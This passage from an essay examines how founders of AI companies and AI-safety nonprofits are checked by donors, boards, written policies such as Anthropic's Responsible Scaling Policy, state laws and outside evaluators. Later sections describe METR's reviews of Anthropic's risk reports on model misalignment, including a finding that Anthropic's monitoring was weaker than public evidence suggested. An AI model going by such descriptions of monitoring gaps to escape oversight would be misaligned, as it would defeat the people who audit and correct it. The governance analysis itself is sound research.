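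A donor's power depends largely on how long an organisation could live without it. If reserves would cover *R* months of full spending and the donor supplies a share *f* of that spending, they will last

*R* / *f* months

after the donor leaves, provided that the other donors stay and costs do not change. With six months' reserves, the minimum under Effective Ventures' policy, and a donor that supplies 80 per cent, that is seven and a half months. A board could easily take longer than that to find a new main donor, especially after a public quarrel with the old one.

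Total reserves can overstate how long many charities could operate without new funding, because donors often tie their gifts to particular projects. In June 2025 Effective Ventures had net current assets worth about 12 months of future costs. But its free reserves, the funds not already committed or invested in property, were £62,563, or about a day and a half of that year's spending apart from grants. The trustees acknowledged that the charity depended on Open Philanthropy for most of its funding, and its main protection was their expectation that the funder would give ample warning if it stopped supporting a project.

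The funder also has a personal authority behind it. In 2024 Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, decided to stop supporting several causes that Open Philanthropy's staff had been funding. The staff could advise against this but not prevent it, and organisations in those areas had to find other donors. Grantees cannot vote Moskovitz or Tuna out, or appeal to anyone above them. The couple have generally left grant decisions to professionals, who publish many of the grants. But an organisation that escapes a founder's authority by relying on one couple's money still depends on gifts, as Weber's disciples did.

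FTX shows how badly it can go when a donor's staff help govern the charities it funds. Bankman-Fried had given money to the effective altruism movement for only a short time, yet his foundation's chief executive was a trustee of Effective Ventures, one of its central charities. The trustees had little experience of checking donors and had not been required to declare their ties to them. The foundation was hard to question because it supplied much of the money and shared two of the charity's trustees. Open Philanthropy is a far more careful funder, but its staff, including Lawsen and Zabel, also sat on the committee that chose CEA's chief executive and on 80,000 Hours' first independent board. They no doubt know the work well, but they would have found it difficult to set aside their employer's interests as a funder.

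Dependence on a main funder can weaken a board even when everybody behaves honestly. In 2022 Effective Ventures bought Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford, as a conference venue, using a grant Open Philanthropy had made for the purpose. The charity later closed the project, wrote £8.6 million off the building's value and sold it for £6 million in November 2025. Trustees who think a purchase is unwise have little reason to say so when their main funder has offered to pay for it and will not move the money to something else.

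Board seats are therefore a poor way for a funder to hold a founder to account, unless the board also includes somebody independent of both. A funder would usually do more good by promising money for two or three years whoever is in charge, as Ruth's donor could, because directors could then dismiss the founder without bankrupting the organisation. The funder could also pay for a review by people whom neither it nor the founder chose. A second large donor would help most.

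AI safety nonprofits may now be gaining a new source of large donations. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away most of their shares, and many employees who hold stock have ties to effective altruism. After the company's listing in November 2026, their gifts could easily exceed what Coefficient Giving spends on AI safety. Nonprofits would then depend less on Moskovitz and Tuna, but those set up to test Anthropic's models or criticise its decisions would be taking money from the people they are supposed to judge.

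## Written rules that are meant to bind the founder

Directors, trustees and donors can check a founder only if they are willing to confront the founder. Written rules should make that easier, because a director can point to a text the founder has already accepted. Weber would have called this legal authority. AI companies have written many rules for themselves since 2023, and several American states have begun to regulate the companies.

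### Two ways out of a rule

A leader who dislikes a rule can obey it, change it or break it. Suppose that obeying costs the leader *C*, changing the rule costs *A*, and breaking it costs *P* if anyone finds out, which happens with probability *q*. These costs include lost trust as well as money. A leader who weighs only the costs will obey when

*C* < *A* and *C* < *qP*.

The strength of the rule therefore depends on whichever is easier for the founder, changing it or breaking it. If a chief executive can rewrite a strict policy at will, *A* is small. If nobody can measure whether the company is keeping a promise, *q* is close to zero. So it helps to ask who wrote the rule, who certifies compliance, who can change it and what follows a breach.

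### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. It had four years to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves, and OpenAI promised it 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then. Shapira was sceptical from the start in *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*.

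Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it never received anything close to 20 per cent. The team got its computing power from the ordinary budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. One source said nobody had told the team how to calculate the figure. It could have meant 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years and the bulk in the fourth.

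A later New Yorker investigation put the team's actual share at 1 to 2 per cent, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*, which matches the last of those readings. At 2 per cent a year, OpenAI would have owed the team 14 per cent in the final year, and it could have claimed until mid-2026 that it was keeping its promise.

The team lasted about ten months. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI folded the work into its broader research, as Goldman (2024) reported. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that by August several other safety researchers had left, along with the co-founder John Schulman.

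OpenAI's leaders promised computing power to a safety team, set the budget that was supposed to honour the promise and could close the team, all without anyone else's agreement. Whatever force the promise had probably came from Sutskever, who lost his board seat four months after OpenAI made it. Computing power was scarce after ChatGPT's success, and OpenAI may have thought other safety work deserved it more. But to protect the promise from such arguments, OpenAI could have stated it in processor-hours, reported the total to independent directors every quarter and required their consent for any cut.

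### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a much more serious attempt at a binding rule. The first version, from September 2023, set out "AI Safety Levels", which matched a model's capabilities to the safeguards it would need. If a model was about to reach the next level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic had to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", according to the original wording quoted in PC Gamer. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the first version also created a Responsible Scaling Officer to oversee compliance.

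Anthropic had published nine versions by July 2026. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes it possible to see which way each one moved:

| Version | Main change | Looser or tighter? |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Allows six months between full evaluations instead of three, and requires new reports on capabilities and safeguards | Looser on timing, tighter on reporting |
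| 2.1, March 2025 | Drops the commitment to define tests for the next safety level in advance | Looser |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Excludes all sophisticated insiders from the threats that level 3 security must stop | Looser |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Ends the unconditional pause, and adds regular risk reports and public safety goals | Looser on pausing, tighter on reporting |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Clarifies the threshold for automated AI research | Little change |
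| 3.2, April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust demand outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Tighter |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Revises the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons | Unclear |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Narrows the threshold for automated AI research, and requires Anthropic to disclose every redaction | Mostly looser |

Some of the early changes followed small breaches. In 2024 Anthropic admitted on its policy page that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and not shown the safety margin its own rule required (Anthropic, 2026). It deserves credit for reporting this unprompted. It then lengthened the interval between evaluations, saying that the three-month deadline had led to rushed, poorer tests. That may well be true, but the company faced little consequence for missing its own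 deadline.

The timing of version 2.2 looks worse, because Anthropic narrowed the level 3 security standard on May 14, 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it launched under that level. Anthropic said the relevant dangers did not depend much on insiders stealing a model. Even if that is right, whoever has to meet a standard is badly placed to decide, a week beforehand, that part of it is unnecessary.

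On February 24, 2026, Version 3.0 replaced the commitment to pause. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had judged that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of its threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling the threshold out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Anthropic said it rewrote the policy because the danger depends on what every developer does. It argued that if one company stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the rest. According to Semafor, one director argued in writing against "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

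Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew he would want to steer towards the Sirens. A commitment to pause is useful for the same reason, since a company needs it most when pausing has become expensive.

Anthropic still commits to delaying a highly capable model in two situations. In the first, it has a clear lead and strong evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that its model is safe, and Anthropic must match them. In the case that worries people most, a close race against at least one careless rival, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. Anthropic also decides for itself which situation it is in.

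Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word. The argument about competitors is reasonable, but Anthropic could have made it in 2023, when it wrote the pause without a condition about competitors. The main change by 2026 was that Anthropic would have had to give up more to keep the commitment.

The dispute resumed in October, when Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode listed the new policy among his reasons for doubting Anthropic. Dario Amodei replied that the company needed flexibility. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the reply, which lists sacrifices the company had made for safety, such as strict limits on biological questions and support for state legislation. These are good evidence of Amodei's intentions, but a binding rule is meant to ensure that outsiders don't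 have to rely on them.

### What Amodei can decide alone

Amodei cannot rewrite the policy by himself. He and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the trust. The trust's directors were not a majority of the board when Anthropic adopted versions 3.0 and 3.4, so they could not have blocked either version on their own, though there is no sign that the board disagreed.

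Amodei has more power over individual decisions. Anthropic's experts draft a risk report every three to six months. Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer then "make the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about training and release. The board and the trust learn of the decision afterwards. The officers Anthropic named in 2023 and 2024, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, were both co-founders, so in those years Amodei shared the decision with another founder.

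The exception is that both the board and the trust must approve the report if Anthropic's case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that its rivals are just as dangerous. This is the closest the trust comes to a veto over a release, though the board could remove this requirement after consulting the trustees.

Under Anthropic's policy, staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, and at least one executive outside the officer's chain of command must receive the reports. If a complaint concerns the officer, a board member must also receive it. The policy has no equivalent requirement for complaints about the chief executive. An outside firm is to check each year whether Anthropic has followed the procedures, but the policy sets no penalty if it has not.

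### OpenAI's leaving agreements

OpenAI's best-enforced rule in these years applied to its staff. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* reports that from at least 2017, the company asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it. If they refused, it threatened to take back shares they had already earned, or make them impossible to sell. If they signed and then harmed its finances or reputation, they were liable without limit. In an article that Futurism quotes, the Vox reporter Kelsey Piper revealed in May 2024 that even admitting the agreement existed was a breach.

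Here, *P* could be several million dollars, and *q* was close to one because public criticism is easy to detect. Most people presumably signed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left in April 2024, refused even though he expected to lose his shares.

These agreements weakened every other check on OpenAI's leaders. The directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 relied on what insiders told them, and former employees are usually the freest to talk.

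Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes a post in which he wrote that the provision should never have been in the documents, and that he had not known about it but should have. Vox then reported that his signature was on documents giving the company broad power over employees' equity. He may have signed them without reading them closely. But if he did not know, lawyers and managers had kept a lifelong ban on criticism in place for about seven years without any director or senior executive stopping it.

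Within days of the first report, OpenAI dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard paperwork and released former employees from it, except where the clause was mutual. The company could impose or lift the ban without anyone else's permission. Keeping it became harder because a journalist had made it public, not because of any check in the company's governance. Anthropic, which had put similar clauses in some severance agreements, also removed them that year. Its policy now bars any such clause that would stop people from raising safety concerns in public.

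### State laws

A law can fix both weaknesses, because the company cannot repeal it and someone else enforces it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Its heaviest duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

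One of those violations is failing to follow the company's own framework. This makes a voluntary promise enforceable, although the company can still rewrite it if it publishes any important change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

A law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises, as SB 53 does, gives even a careful company a reason to keep its ambitious promises out of the legal document. Anthropic handles SB 53 in a separate compliance framework, outside its Responsible Scaling Policy, so breaking the policy probably does not break the law. Calvin complained that the compliance framework is weaker and contains no binding provisions on how the company uses models internally. Amodei defended the arrangement as a matter of flexibility, and both may be right.

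New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). California and New York rely mostly on what companies disclose, so the audits could matter more than any of the fines. The audits' effect will depend largely on how independent the auditors are in practice, especially if companies choose and pay them, as they do their financial auditors.

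The fines are small. Even for a company that only just reaches the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. The laws matter more for the information they can bring out, because an attorney general who can sue can also demand documents, and a false public statement about safety becomes a legal risk.

SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. A company may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or their own managers about a catastrophic danger. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel and pass the reports to officers and directors every quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director, the company does not have to give that person a copy. This provision is the one most directly aimed at a powerful founder, but it does not cover everyone who might know something.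 For example, it might not protect a finance manager who found that a safety team was not getting its promised computers.

Founders cannot change these laws, but they can lobby to replace them. Amodei says Anthropic played a key role in passing SB 53 and argued for a stronger version. In autumn 2026, someone leaked a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. The bill would have overridden significant parts of state law, and Mowshowitz did not think it was clearly better than passing no bill. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the matter better.

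### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

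The companies will therefore hire their auditors a month before the standards exist. Cotra (2026) raises a deeper problem in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, arguing that auditing is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. A safety auditor has mostly the company's own reasoning to assess, whereas an accountant can compare a company's books with accounting rules.

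The accord may still matter most at SpaceX, where the board cannot dismiss Elon Musk. He has now agreed to an outside auditor, two years after xAI dropped its yearly outside assessment. But the commitment is voluntary, so he could drop the auditor too, though doing so would be politically embarrassing.

### What an outside reviewer could see

Anthropic's arrangements with METR, the evaluator that Beth Barnes leads, show how such auditing has worked so far. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that there was little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. They read the internal version of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), which includes examples that the public version leaves out.

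METR's reviewers worked from that document alone, so they could assess Anthropic's reasoning but largely had to accept its account of the evidence. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after hearing its comments. In a full outside review under the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic may stop reviewers from publishing confidential information but nothing else. But it has to commission such a review only if the trust asks for one, or if it concludes that a model has crossed its threshold for automated AI research and the public report has important redactions.

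The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The withheld examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so people who read only the public report would have been too reassured.

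METR soon got much better access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR staff would have access similar to employees'. Six of them received company equipment and office space, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), but Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions.

It used that right in November. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from the models in use on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed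 an early-warning threshold. METR could publish everything it wrote when it had seen little, but once it had seen a great deal, the public had to take its conclusions largely on trust, much as METR had earlier taken Anthropic's evidence.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, partly because METR has too few staff. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges also objects to Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks, because Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time, whereas a bank cannot remove its supervisor.

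Gyges is right about authority, but METR has still been useful. Its reviewers have repeatedly contradicted Anthropic in print. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version as a result. METR can supply facts and judgement, but the board, the trust or a state attorney general must currently impose any consequences.

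### Rules that age

The strongest objection to all such rules is that AI changes too fast for them. Anthropic's experience supports this. It had to drop a required safety margin because nobody could measure it reliably, and it rewrote its definition of automated AI research in both April and July 2026, admitting that the idea had "proven difficult to operationalize". A policy frozen in 2023 would have forced staff to spend time on outdated tests while missing newer dangers. People who have to follow rules that look foolish also lose respect for them.

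Written thresholds can work even in a fast-moving field. In August 2026, OpenAI paused parts of its Astra model's development after internal tests showed the model had crossed a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). Although OpenAI ran the tests, chose the response itself, and released the model within a few months, it had decided in advance what would count as dangerous and acted on that decision.

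Because rules sometimes need to change, a company still has to settle who may change them and how quickly. It could let stricter rules take effect at once but make any loosening wait several months and require the consent of people the chief executive does not control. It could forbid loosening a threshold while deciding about a model close to it. Such a ban would have stopped Anthropic from relaxing its security standard eight days before it had to comply. A company also needs a body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, that can order a halt over dangers no threshold anticipates.

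When rules are slow to amend, a company might have to obey a bad one for months while a rival pulls ahead. A shorter wait for changes that the independent body supports unanimously would reduce this risk. Anthropic already publishes each new version of its policy with a list of changes. It could add most of the remaining protection by requiring the trust's consent, rather than just consulting it, for any change that loosens the policy.
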